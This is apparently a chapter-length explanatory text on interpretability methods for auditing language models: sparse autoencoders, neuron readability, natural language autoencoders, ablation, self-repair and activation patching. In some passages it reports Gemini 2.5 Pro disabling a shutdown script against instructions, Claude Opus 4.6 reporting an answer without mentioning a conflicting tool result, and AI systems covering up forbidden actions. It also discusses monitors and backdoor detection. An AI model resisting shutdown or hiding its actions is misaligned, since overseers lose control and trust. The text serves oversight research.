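A sparse autoencoder does not depend on the model's vocabulary. It is a second network that learns its own list of concepts, called features, from a large store of recorded activations. Its design assumes that each list of activations is a sum of a few features, drawn from a stock that may be much larger than the number of activations. It computes

f = max(0, A × h + a)

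ĥ = B × f + b

where f holds the strength of every feature, ĥ is the autoencoder's attempt to rebuild h, and training sets the tables A and B and the constants a and b. A common form of training minimises the squared difference between h and ĥ plus a penalty on the total strength of the features. The penalty pushes most strengths to zero.

Each feature has a fixed direction, which is a list of numbers as long as h. Suppose one feature's direction is (1, 0) and another's is (0.6, 0.8). The activation list (5, 4) then equals 2 × (1, 0) + 5 × (0.6, 0.8). An auditor can't see either feature in the numbers 5 and 4, but the autoencoder gives the features' strengths as 2 and 5.

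The features have no names, so a person or a language model labels each one by looking at the passages that activate it most strongly and guessing what they have in common. When an auditor reports that a "deception" feature was active, the activation is measured, but the label is a guess that may not fit the passages that activate the feature more weakly. Even if the label is accurate, the feature shows only that a direction was present, so the auditor still has to test whether the model used it. To read activity without altering it, the auditor runs the autoencoder on the saved copy and discards ĥ. Replacing h with ĥ in the model would alter the run, because the two are never exactly equal.

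Nanda and colleagues spent much of 2024 working on sparse autoencoders and were disappointed with the results. Probes built on a few readable features mostly did no better on unfamiliar data than ordinary probes, contrary to what the team had expected. They also found it hard to interpret progress on reconstruction, since nobody knew how small the error had to be before an auditor could trust the features. But autoencoders revealed things that nobody had been looking for, such as separate internal signals for people and places that a model knows facts about and for those it doesn't. The team concluded that autoencoders are powerful for discovery, but that someone with a definite question does better to build a dataset for it. For an auditor, that usually means using the dataset to train a probe.

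### Whether single neurons are readable

Researchers turned to sparse autoencoders because single neurons seemed impossible to read. One neuron in an image model, for example, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons packs unrelated concepts into the same neurons. If so, the mixture in any one neuron is nearly arbitrary, and the inputs that activate it most strongly reveal little.

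Early measurements suggested that most individual neurons are hard to interpret. In 2023 Anthropic researchers rated neurons in a small one-layer language model on a scale up to 14, and the median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater could form no hypothesis about it. An OpenAI project the same year found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable on its most generous measure. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay by Nick Cammarata, reports both figures but rejects the conclusion people drew from them. Cammarata started the OpenAI project, helped find the image-model circuit that first persuaded people of superposition, and now works at the interpretability company Goodfire.

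He and his colleagues examined Qwen3-32B, an open language model, treating the positive and negative sides of each neuron's activation as separate "poles." A neuron with one job when its activation is positive and an unrelated job when it is negative therefore counts as two readable poles, where earlier researchers might have counted one mixed neuron. The team estimates that roughly 90% of the model's poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood.

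Cammarata blames the early results on weak tools and on design flaws in older networks. When he retrained the image model InceptionV1 with modern design changes but the same size and data, the share of readable neurons in its last layer rose from almost none to between 99% and 100%. He thinks most of the remaining mixing comes from neurons extending to neighbouring concepts during training. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might mistake its inputs for an arbitrary mixture.

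The 90% is a preliminary estimate, and Cammarata warns that it depends on the threshold for counting a response. A neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, so if weak responses count, more neurons are classified as responding to several related subjects. Deciding what counts as one subject is also partly a matter of taste.

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as sparse autoencoder features do, which removes one reason for training an autoencoder. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) measured how many neurons a model needs at once. The model they tested sends each token through a few groups of neurons, called experts. Keeping only the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts raised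 the model's prediction error by 2.9%.

That result came from one model. The forum post *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured 23 open models, allowing the same 2.9% rise in error. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for a token fell from 37.9% to 21.5% as the models grew. But the largest model still needed about twenty times as many neurons as the smallest, because it has so many more of them. An auditor following a single token through a large model therefore has more neurons to examine, even if each one is clear.

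The older studies had looked at which inputs strongly activate a neuron. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), which Anthropic published in November, looked at what the neuron then contributes. Each neuron adds one fixed list of numbers, multiplied by its activation, to the running total. Shone and Dunlap used the Jacobian lens to read that list. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once.

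One neuron in an open Llama model fires both for a password-cracking program called John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases it contributes the token "John". Judged only by its inputs, the neuron looks like an arbitrary mixture, and an automated description of when it fires doesn't mention the name.

This reconciles much of the old evidence with the new, since a neuron can fire on unrelated inputs and still do one thing. It does not confirm Cammarata's 90% figure, because Shone and Dunlap counted unrelated contributions at the same moment, while he counted a neuron's functions across all its inputs. Their method also has the same limits as the lens, including its trouble with concepts longer than a token. They also found that an experimenter usually has to change many neurons before a model gets a fact wrong, although those neurons generally concern related concepts.

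*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026) used neurons to detect harmful text. They generally worked better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Neurons are therefore useful to an auditor mainly when there are no labelled examples to train a classifier on.

All this work used models whose weights are public. The forum author testingthewaters (2026) points out in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that nobody outside the leading companies can tell whether it applies to their unpublished designs, though some of it probably does. Even if Cammarata's figures hold for those designs too, nobody would understand 2% to 4% of the poles. In a network with a million neurons, and so two million poles, that is 40,000 to 80,000. An auditor would have to account for them before claiming that the network had no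 hidden aim.

### Natural language autoencoders

Lenses and sparse autoencoders both give their readings as weighted lists of tokens or features. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool, developed at Anthropic, that gives its readings in ordinary prose instead. The tool consists of two language models, both made from copies of the model under study. The verbalizer takes one list of activations and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The reconstructor reads only those paragraphs and tries to rebuild the original activations.

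Training rewards the pair for a small reconstruction error. For each list of activations in the version they released for open models, the verbalizer writes several descriptions, and training makes it more likely to write the ones from which the reconstructor came closest. The reconstructor meanwhile learns to map each description to the right numbers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measure success by the fraction of variance explained:

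FVE = 1 − (average squared error) / (average squared distance of the activations from their mean)

If the squared error averages 0.15 and the squared distance from the mean averages 0.5, the fraction of variance explained (FVE) is 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7. Perfect reconstruction gives 1, and always guessing the mean gives 0.

This objective does not reward descriptions for being true or readable. In some early experiments, the verbalizer's output drifted into garbled text while the FVE rose. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore begin with a warm start, in which they ask another Claude model to read snippets of text and guess what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each, then train both modules on these guesses. The warm start typically brings the FVE to between 0.3 and 0.4, and further training raises it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

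The tool helped explain why early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language, such as Russian. The descriptions suggested that the model had, on slight evidence, represented the user as a native Russian speaker long before it wrote any Russian. In five such conversations, each with a different language, the descriptions repeatedly mentioned the language the model would switch to and hardly mentioned any other. The researchers guessed that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with an untranslated answer, and they found such examples when they searched the training data.

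In another case, the user gave Claude Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer is 491 and told it to use a calculation tool, which the researchers had rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before calling the tool. A separate analysis based on sparse autoencoder features supported this and showed that the model drew more strongly on its own earlier answer than on the tool's. In both cases, the hypothesis came from the descriptions and was confirmed by other evidence.

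#### How accurate the descriptions are

Researchers can't look up what a model was "thinking", so they check the claims that a description makes about the input text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the tool for Claude Opus 4.6 on ordinary passages and had a smaller Claude model split each description into claims and judge them. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* (2026) reports that the smaller model judged 64% of claims about a passage's theme to be true, compared with 28% of claims that named a person, place or other entity and 24% of claims about details such as quotations. Most of the false claims were related to the passage's subject. For a passage about Korean historical records, for example, the tool named a chronicle that the passage never mentioned.

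Training did not reduce the rate of false claims. Two signs help separate true claims from false ones, but neither is reliable. True claims are more likely to recur in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens, and deleting a true claim usually damages the reconstruction more than deleting a false one.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also checked whether the two modules had developed a private code, in which odd word choices carry information that a human reader would miss. They shuffled the paragraphs, paraphrased them and translated them into French. The FVE fell only slightly each time, so the reconstructor seems to rely mostly on the ordinary meaning of the text.

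The researchers also tested a description by changing the model's activity. When Claude Opus 4.6 was about to complete a couplet with "rabbit", they rewrote the description of its activity to point to "mouse", converted both versions back into activations and added the difference to the model's own. When they added it strongly enough, the model stopped ending the line with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. This worked only about half the time and mangled some of the verses, but it is still evidence that the description had captured something the model used.

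*How robust are natural language autoencoders* describes a harder test on the small open model Qwen2.5-7B, comparing a tool trained in the normal way with one whose warm start consisted of deliberately false statements about each text. After full training, the normal tool had an FVE of 0.70 and the other 0.68. Claude Opus 4.8 then judged their claims about 1,000 new texts and, giving partial credit, rated 7.6% of the normal tool's claims plausible and 0.7% of the other's. As the normal tool trained, its FVE rose from 0.61 to 0.70, but its share of plausible claims fell from 21% to 7.6%.

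False descriptions can support good reconstruction partly because they contain a little truth. Claude nearly always quoted the last words of a text correctly, even when told to write only falsehoods. When the experimenters trained a tool on just the paragraph about the last token, its FVE still reached 0.67. The rest of a description, the part that would interest an auditor, may therefore contribute little to the score.

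The experiment also produced some evidence in the method's favor. When the experimenters added a sentence about destroying Carthage to every description in the warm start, further training removed it within 100 steps, because it took up space without helping reconstruction. Qwen2.5-7B is also small and old, and the tool for Claude Opus 4.6 produced far more accurate claims, although its FVE was only 0.61. But these results rule out using the FVE as evidence that a description is true.

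An auditor can reasonably treat a theme that recurs over many tokens as a hypothesis and test it with another method, but a single striking sentence deserves little weight. The accuracy figures concern claims about the text, which anyone can check. Claims about the model's aims or suspicions may be more or less accurate. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that the verbalizer is itself a language model, so it might infer things that the activations do not contain. A probe or a sparse autoencoder does much simpler arithmetic, which leaves less room for such inferences, but the verbalizer may be able to extract information that no weighted sum can.

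It is also hard to interpret what a description omits, because the model may encode something, such as the trigger of a backdoor, in a form that the verbalizer cannot describe. Each description runs to about 500 tokens, so describing every token of a 10,000-token conversation would mean generating about five million tokens, and auditors therefore describe only a sample. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for unspoken signs that Claude Opus 4.6 had recognised a test, they sampled 50 tokens from each conversation.

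### Why two research teams moved away from complete explanation

In December 2025 Nanda and colleagues announced that Google DeepMind's team had stopped trying to fully reverse-engineer neural networks, a goal they judged still far out of reach. The field's useful results had come from very incomplete understanding, and the team thought it could do more good by starting from a practical problem and measuring whether a method helped. They had learned from their year of work on sparse autoencoders that researchers can improve a technical score for months without finding out whether their tool is useful.

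They now advise trying the simplest method first. In one investigation, Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, was solving mathematics problems on a computer that was due to shut the model down before it finished. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when told to allow the shutdown. Without needing to look at the model's activations, the team read the reasoning it wrote out before acting and found that it was treating the instructions to solve the problems and to allow the shutdown as competing tasks. When they made clear in the prompt that shutdown took priority, the model always complied.

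On this view, reading internal activity is worth doing to discover things nobody thought to ask about and to answer questions that simpler methods cannot settle. The team does not claim to have shown that complete explanation is impossible, and its members disagree about how much effort should still go into open-ended research. Neel Nanda, who leads the team, has expressed a stronger view. According to Robert Wiblin, who interviewed him for a podcast, Nanda thinks the most ambitious version of the field is probably dead and sees no path to a deep and reliable understanding of what AI systems are thinking.

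Cammarata draws the opposite lesson from his neurons and believes the prospects for mechanistic interpretability are far better than he had feared. Anthropic's team has not followed him, and Lindsey (2026) explained its priorities in *Interpretability team priorities update*, published on 3 December 2026, ten days after Shone and Dunlap's results. Over the past year, the team had shifted from trying to explain networks fully to work likely to help with safety within about 18 months. It had found a model's mechanisms difficult to explain completely, while translating activations into text was proving tractable.

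Lindsey also notes that newer models do more of their work without writing it down, which weakens the advice to start with a model's written reasoning. Anthropic found Claude Mythos 5.2 much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI found that the reasoning of its GPT-6 Astra is less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. AI systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what was happening inside them at the time. Anthropic now runs monitors based on these reading tools on its production models, but Lindsey's team does not consider the monitors reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

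## Removing parts of a network to learn what they do

An auditor can test whether a model uses the information that a probe or a lens detects by removing the component that carries it and checking whether the output changes. This intervention, called an ablation, either removes the component's contribution during a run or replaces it with a neutral value. The component may be one neuron, an attention head or a whole layer.

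Ablation is the closest counterpart to dissection. It resembles how neurologists have learned about the brain from patients with injuries, except that the auditor can choose exactly what to damage.

### What to put in the removed part's place

Later layers do arithmetic on the numbers they receive, so an auditor who removes a component must replace its output with some value. The simplest replacement is zero, which adds nothing to the running total. But Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, point out that zero is arbitrary. Suppose a neuron's activation always lies between 9 and 11, and training has fitted the later layers to a value of about 10. Setting the neuron to zero removes the small variations that carry information, but also shifts the input to every later layer by about 10. If the network's output then becomes much worse, the shift may be the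 cause.

Replacing the activation with its average, 10, avoids this problem because it removes what varies between inputs and keeps what is constant. Wang and colleagues used averages to study how GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". They averaged each attention head's output over sentences with the same grammar but three unrelated names. This kept the information about grammar but removed the information about which name occurred twice. Averaging over sentences in which one name always occurs twice would have kept the information that a name was repeated, which helps the model with the task. The result therefore depends on which inputs go into the average.

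Replacing an activation with an average can also fail to remove anything. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) describes how this can happen when an experimenter averages each position in the text separately. If only one prompt is long enough to reach the last position, the average there is that prompt's own activation.

Resample ablation replaces a component's activation with its activation on another input, chosen at random. The component really does produce this value, but the result depends on which input the auditor draws, so the auditor has to repeat the experiment with many inputs.

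Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, show that a badly chosen value can do something quite different from removal. Suppose a neuron's activation is 4 when a statement is true and 2 when it is false. Setting it to 3 removes the distinction. Setting it to 0 on a true statement gives the later layers a stronger signal of falsehood than a false statement does. Ahmad and colleagues measure this with

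λ = 2(m − v)/Δ

where v is the replacement value, m is the midpoint between the two normal activations, and Δ is the activation for the opposite statement minus the activation for this one. A λ of 1 means no disturbance, 0 means that the signal is gone and −1 means a full reversal. Here λ = 2 × (3 − 0)/(2 − 4) = −3. On a false statement, the same zero gives λ = 3, so it triples the signal that the auditor meant to remove.

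The choice of replacement matters more in some cases than in others. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) cut a model down to the components needed for one task, and had to keep more of them when using zeros than when using averages. But *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026), which removed weights instead of activations, found that zero and the overall average gave nearly the same results, because the average weight was already close to zero. An auditor can check whether the choice matters by repeating the main tests with a second replacement, as *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) did. A finding that appears with only one replacement may be a product of the method.

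### Two components that can each do the job alone

Suppose someone has trained a network to misbehave when a secret phrase appears. Two neurons, A and B, each have an activation of 1 when the phrase is present and 0 otherwise. The network misbehaves whenever A + B is greater than 0.5. An auditor who knows the phrase, but not the mechanism, runs the network on it and sets neurons to zero:

| Neurons removed | A + B | Behaviour |
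|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | Misbehaves |
| A | 1 | Misbehaves |
| B | 1 | Misbehaves |
| A and B | 0 | Normal |

When either of two neurons, A and B, is enough to make a network misbehave, removing one has no effect, but removing both stops the misbehaviour completely. An auditor who removes neurons only one at a time will give both a score of zero and conclude that neither has anything to do with the misbehaviour, even though together they are the whole mechanism. Removing A shows only that the network can misbehave without A as long as B is working.

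Removing one neuron at a time overstates the neurons' combined effect if the network needs both to misbehave. With a threshold of 1.5, removing either neuron stops the misbehaviour completely, so an auditor who adds the two separate effects will attribute 200% of the behaviour to the pair.

Testing combinations solves the problem only in small networks, because a network with 1,000 components has 499,500 pairs and about 166 million sets of three. An auditor can instead remove a large group and put components back one at a time. In the example, restoring A alone brings the misbehaviour back, so A is sufficient to cause it. But removing a large group may also disrupt behaviour unrelated to the question.

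Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern in GPT-2 small, which has a block of neurons in each of its 12 layers. The model still did well on the task about Mary and John when they removed any one block except the first, but it could no longer do the task when they removed all the blocks after the first. Some blocks may compensate for the removal of others, although eleven small drops in performance could also add up to a large one.

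### DeepMind's neuron-deletion experiments

In *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018), Morcos, Barrett and colleagues at DeepMind used ablation to test whether the neurons that people can interpret are also the ones that matter most. Much of the earlier work had focused on interpretable neurons, such as those in image models that are active only for pictures of cats. The researchers studied three networks, which classified handwritten digits, small photographs and larger photographs. They deleted neurons by fixing their activations at zero and measured how much worse the network performed. In the two photograph networks, they deleted feature maps, which are groups of neurons that respond to the same pattern in different parts of an image. They used zero because they found that replacing activations with their averages did more damage.

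They measured readability by how strongly a neuron favoured one class of image:

selectivity = (a − b)/(a + b)

Here a is the neuron's average activation for the class that activates it most, and b is its average for all the others. A neuron that averages 9 for cats and 1 for everything else has a selectivity of 8/10, or 0.8.

In the digit network, a unit's selectivity was almost unrelated to the damage caused by deleting it (correlation 0.095). In the network for small photographs, the correlation was −0.428, so deleting more selective units tended to do less damage, mainly because of a pattern in the early layers. Morcos and Barrett concluded in *Understanding deep learning through neuron deletion* (2018) that "cat neurons" were no more important than confusing ones. An auditor who examined only the readable neurons would have missed much of what these networks relied on.

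Morcos and colleagues also trained networks on images with shuffled labels, which a network can only memorise. As the researchers deleted more neurons, these networks lost accuracy faster than networks trained on correct labels. Among 200 networks trained on the same correctly labelled photographs, the five that did best on new images withstood deletion better than the five that did worst.

Later studies of readable neurons disagreed with each other. According to *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020), one follow-up confirmed the result for single deletions, but when it deleted many neurons together, it found signs that selectivity was beneficial. Another study found that deleting neurons selective for linguistic features did more damage than deleting less selective ones. That paper suggests that the studies conflict because they relied on single deletions, which mislead when several neurons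 do the same job. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) adds that deleting single neurons cannot show whether a network benefits from having selective neurons.

The 2018 measure of readability was also narrow. A neuron that detects fur is easy to understand, but it has a low selectivity score because it responds to cats, dogs and bears. Morcos and colleagues acknowledged that they had not tested selectivity for features like this. If Cammarata is right that about 90% of the poles in one recent language model have one main function, there are few confusing neurons to compare with the readable ones. Redundancy is still a problem, since Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons before a model got a fact wrong.

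### Self-repair

Redundancy is harder to notice when later components change what they do after a removal. Because each component adds its output to a running total, an auditor can calculate how much of a token's final score comes directly from one attention head. If a head contributes 0.5 but removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, changes in later components have made up the other 0.3, an effect researchers call self-repair.

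Wang and colleagues found an early case of self-repair in GPT-2 small. When they removed the heads that normally copy the name "Mary" to the output, other heads did the copying instead. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, measured self-repair in a DeepMind model with 7 billion weights, using 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about the sport Honus Wagner played. They replaced the output of one layer at a time with its output on other prompts. When they did this to a middle layer, changes in later layers restored about 70% of the lost score. In some cases a later attention layer contributed more. Later blocks of neurons, which normally lower the score of the leading token, also lowered it less. Wang and colleagues had suspected that self-repair came from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network. The DeepMind model was trained without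 dropout, so dropout can't be the general explanation.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed single attention heads from several families of models while the models processed ordinary text. Self-repair, the remaining network's compensation for the missing head, was usually incomplete and varied widely between tokens. On some tokens it exceeded the head's original contribution, so removing a helpful head raised the score of the correct token.

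Rushing and Nanda traced part of self-repair to simple arithmetic. Before the last multiplication, a language model divides its list of activations by a measure of the list's size. Removing a head usually makes the list smaller, so the model divides by a smaller number and every remaining contribution grows. Suppose the correct token has a score of 15, the removed head contributed 0.5, and the other contributions grow by 2%. The score becomes 14.5 × 1.02, or 14.79, a fall of 0.21 rather than 0.5. They estimate that this rescaling accounts for roughly 30% of self-repair, though they don't regard the figure as precise.

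Repair can occur without anything switching on after the damage. In an example from Rushing and Nanda, an early component adds 1 to a score and a later one responds by subtracting 0.7. Removing the early component also ends the subtraction, so the score falls by 0.3 instead of 1.

Ahmad and colleagues argue that self-repair in general works this way. They studied four open models that judged statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried slightly more than half of the effect on the answer. The researchers set these neurons to several values between normal (λ = 1) and fully reversed (λ = −1), and measured how much 81 later components contributed to the right answer. For 68 of them, the contribution E followed roughly a straight line:

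E = c + γλ

The slope γ was negative for 52 components, so they contributed more as the signal weakened. A backup that switched on only after serious damage would have produced a flat line followed by a rise. Lines fitted to three values of λ also predicted the contributions at values in between. Rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the effect in this experiment. That does not refute the earlier estimate of 30%, because Ahmad and colleagues altered a signal in a few neurons, whereas Rushing and Nanda removed whole heads. Ahmad and colleagues also studied only one task, and chose components whose outputs were linked to words about truth and falsehood.

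Other evidence shows that components often oppose each other in undamaged models. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that in five of seven model families, each layer tends to cancel part of what the previous layer added.

The newest measurements suggest that self-repair weakens as models grow. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) gave the task about Mary and John to six models with between 410 million and 12 billion weights. When the removed heads had directly contributed 0.5 to the right name's lead over the wrong one, the smallest model recovered the whole loss, while the largest still lost about 0.38. One reason is that certain other heads normally reduce the right name's lead, and they reduce it less after the removal. Their normal reduction is about 1.1 in the smallest model but only 0.2 in the largest,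 so the smallest has more to regain. An auditor therefore can't assume that a part which seems unimportant in a small model is also unimportant in a larger one. The study covers only one kind of sentence, and even its largest model is small by commercial standards.

An auditor can detect self-repair by holding later components at their normal outputs during the ablation. In another test on the smallest model, Gupta and colleagues removed heads that had directly contributed about 0.80 to the right name's lead. The lead rose by 0.07, as if the heads had been slightly harmful. When the researchers also held the heads that responded to the removal at their normal outputs, the lead fell by 0.73. This fall is better evidence of what the removed heads do in the model that people use, though the rise of 0.07 is the right figure for predicting the effect of deleting them.

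### Lesions in a chip whose design is known

Conclusions drawn from ablating parts of a network are hard to check because nobody knows the right answer. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) therefore tried the methods of neuroscience on a system that engineers understand completely, the MOS 6502 processor in early home computers such as the Apple I. They used a detailed simulation of its 3,510 transistors and chose three video games as its "behaviours": Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

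For each lesion, Jonas and Kording forced one transistor to stay on and checked whether the game still drew its first picture. Lesions to 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, lesions to 200 stopped two, and lesions to 186 stopped only one. The rest had no visible effect. A neuroscientist with these results might claim to have found a "Donkey Kong transistor". Jonas and Kording call such a finding "grossly misleading", because the transistors carry out simple operations, such as adding binary digits, that aren't specific to any game.

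Recording the transistors' activity without disabling any of them was also misleading. The activity of some transistors closely followed the brightness of the latest point on the screen, but the researchers knew that none of these transistors was directly related to it.

An auditor could make the same mistake with a network. Suppose removing an attention head stops a model from refusing dangerous requests. The head might detect danger, or it might carry information about the end of the user's message, which the model needs for many kinds of reply. Testing the damaged model on other tasks helps distinguish these possibilities, but a few tasks may not be enough. Each of the 186 transistors looked specific to one game because the other two still started without it.

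Jonas and Kording partly defend lesions. Starting a game uses many of the chip's functions at once, and they think the results would have meant more if the chip had been repeating a single calculation. Auditors of language models can come closer to isolating a single calculation by choosing prompts that differ in one respect. They can also combine ablation with other evidence. When Wang and colleagues concluded that certain heads copy names, they relied both on the harm to the model from removing those heads and on a calculation of what the heads would write if they attended only to a given name. That name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

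Another reply is that a chip is a poor model of a network. Disabling any one of 44% of the chip's transistors stopped every game, whereas networks often keep working after losing a single part. This makes ablation less reliable in networks, since removing a part may have no visible effect only because another part takes over its role. *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* (2022) proposes trying neuroscience's methods on artificial networks instead of chips, but concedes that the results would be hard to verify without knowing how those networks work.

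Jonas and Kording also set a demanding standard by wanting the methods to recover the kind of account that an engineering student learns, from single transistors up to the whole processor. An auditor may only need to know whether a hiring model's scores depend on an applicant's postcode. If removing the component that carries the postcode changes the scores, and the change holds up with different replacement values, the auditor has good evidence that the scores depend on it. If the scores stay the same, another component may still be supplying the postcode.

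## Replacing internal activity, and states the model never reaches by itself

If removing a component changes a hiring model's scores, the auditor knows the component matters but not what information it carries. Activation patching can help identify that information. The auditor copies the component's activations from a run on one application into a run on another that differs only in the postcode. If the component carries the postcode, the score should move towards the one the model gave the first application.

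Replacing internal activity with activity copied from another input is a stricter test than removing it, because the auditor predicts a particular new output, not just some change. But the replacement mixes activations from two inputs, and the combination may be one that no single input would produce.

### Activation patching

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, explain the method with a model that knows where famous landmarks are:

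1. Run the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and save the activations of one component, such as an attention head or a block of neurons.
2. Start a run on "The Colosseum is in".
3. When the run reaches the chosen component, overwrite its activations with the saved ones and let the run continue.

If the model answers "Paris" instead of "Rome", the component probably helps it recall locations. If it answers with an unrelated word, the patch may only have disrupted the run.

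A component usually carries several kinds of information, and this procedure replaces them all. To replace only one, the experimenter chooses a direction v, a list of numbers scaled to length 1, and changes only the activity along it:

new h_B = h_B + (p_A − p_B) × v

Here h_B is the activation list in the run that receives the patch, and p_A and p_B are the weighted sums v·h_A and v·h_B, which measure the activity along v in each run. Suppose v is (0.6, 0.8), h_A is (5, 0) and h_B is (0, 5). Then p_A is 3, p_B is 4, and the new list is (0, 5) − (0.6, 0.8) = (−0.6, 4.2). Its amount along v is now 3, as in run A, and the part of h_B at right angles to v is unchanged.

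### Distributed alignment search

The experimenter rarely knows the right direction in advance. Distributed alignment search (DAS) finds one by training:

1. The experimenter states a hypothesis about a variable inside the model. In the sentences about Mary and John, for example, the model might record whether the repeated name came first or second.
2. The experimenter collects pairs of prompts and works out what the model should answer if it received the variable's value from the other prompt and nothing else changed.
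3. A program patches along a trial direction, compares the model's answer with the predicted one, and uses gradients to improve the direction. The model's own weights stay fixed.
4. The experimenter tests the finished direction on new pairs. The share of answers that match the prediction is the interchange intervention accuracy.

For a variable that needs more than one direction, DAS learns a matrix that converts the activations into new coordinates. It then swaps the coordinates assigned to the variable and converts the result back.

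The training rewards any direction that produces the predicted answer, even if the model does not ordinarily use it. High accuracy therefore shows that the experimenter can control the answer. Whether it also reveals the model's own mechanism depends on the states the patches create.

### States outside the natural range

Both methods assume that the model could have reached the altered state on some ordinary input. In *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) observe that researchers often don't test this assumption, even though some experiments multiply a feature's strength by as much as 15.

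Copying values from natural states can also produce a state the model never reaches by itself. Suppose a layer has two activations, and its natural states fill a circle of radius 1 centred on (0, 0). The states (1, 0) and (0, 1) both lie on the edge. If an experimenter combines the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1), the result is (1, 1), which is √2, or about 1.41, from the centre and so outside the circle.

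Many patches stay within the natural range. Combining (0.5, 0) with (0, 0.5) gives (0.5, 0.5), which is only 0.71 from the centre. But Grant and colleagues prove that some of the possible combinations will fall outside the range unless each activation can take any of its values regardless of the others. For two activations with no gaps in their ranges, this condition requires the natural states to fill a rectangle with sides parallel to the axes. Activations that rise and fall together don't meet it.

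The researchers then tested three methods on language models with 7 or 8 billion weights. They used mean-difference patching, which adds the average difference between the activations for two kinds of input, sparse autoencoders, which replace activations with a reconstruction of them, and DAS. They compared the altered states with natural ones using the earth mover's distance, which measures how far one cloud of points must move, on average, to match another. For all three methods, the distance was greater than between two sets of natural states, even where the interventions produced the predicted answers very reliably. Grant and colleagues stress that this does not make the methods' findings wrong, since some departures from natural states are harmless.

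### Harmless and pernicious departures

Moving activations outside their natural range does not undermine most claims if the change does not affect later layers. For example, if the next layer uses only the sum of two activations, an experimenter can add 3 to one and subtract 3 from the other without changing anything downstream, however unusual the new state is.

Grant and colleagues call a departure pernicious when it wakes a pathway that ordinary inputs never use. They built a small network to show how this can happen. It has four activations, a, b, c and d, which feed three neurons:

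n1 = max(0, 0.75a + 0.25b + 0.5d − 0.5)

n2 = max(0, b − 0.5)

n3 = max(0, a + b − c − d)

The network assigns an input to class A if any neuron is active, and otherwise to class B. Each class has two natural states. An experimenter who wants to turn B into A adds the average difference between the classes, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), to each B state:

| State | a, b, c, d | n1, n2, n3 | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
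| First natural A | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0.25, 0, 0 | A |
| Second natural A | 0, 1, 1, 0 | 0, 0.5, 0 | A |
| First natural B | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | B |
| Second natural B | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 | B |
| First B, patched | 0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5 | 0, 0, 0.5 | A |
| Second B, patched | 0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5 | 0.25, 0, 0 | A |

Both patches succeed, but in the first patched state the result comes entirely from n3, which is inactive in every natural state. When the researchers moved that patched state to the nearest mixture of natural A states, n3 became inactive and the network no longer chose A. Someone who saw only the outputs of the two patches would miss this and conclude that the network uses the added direction to distinguish A from B.

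An intervention can also have effects that appear only in some contexts. Grant and colleagues added a third class, C, and a context signal to the network. With the signal at 0.9, the patch changed the network's classification from A to C, although a signal that weak would never produce C in an ordinary run. An experimenter who tested the patch only with weaker signals would have missed this. The researchers therefore recommend repeating an intervention in different contexts, but admit that nobody can test them all.

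Whether a departure from the states a network reaches by itself is a problem depends on the auditor's claim. If the claim is only that a patch can force the network to choose A, it doesn't matter that n3 caused the choice, but it does matter if the claim is that the network normally distinguishes A from B in this way.

Grant and colleagues also trained DAS to produce states near the average of natural states with the intended values. On artificial data, this reduced the earth mover's distance between the produced and natural states from 0.032 to 0.007, while accuracy stayed above 99%. In a language model, adding the same goal to the usual training also brought the states closer to natural ones without lowering accuracy. The researchers warn that this reduces but does not eliminate the risk of activating a hidden pathway.

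### The dispute between Makelov and Wu

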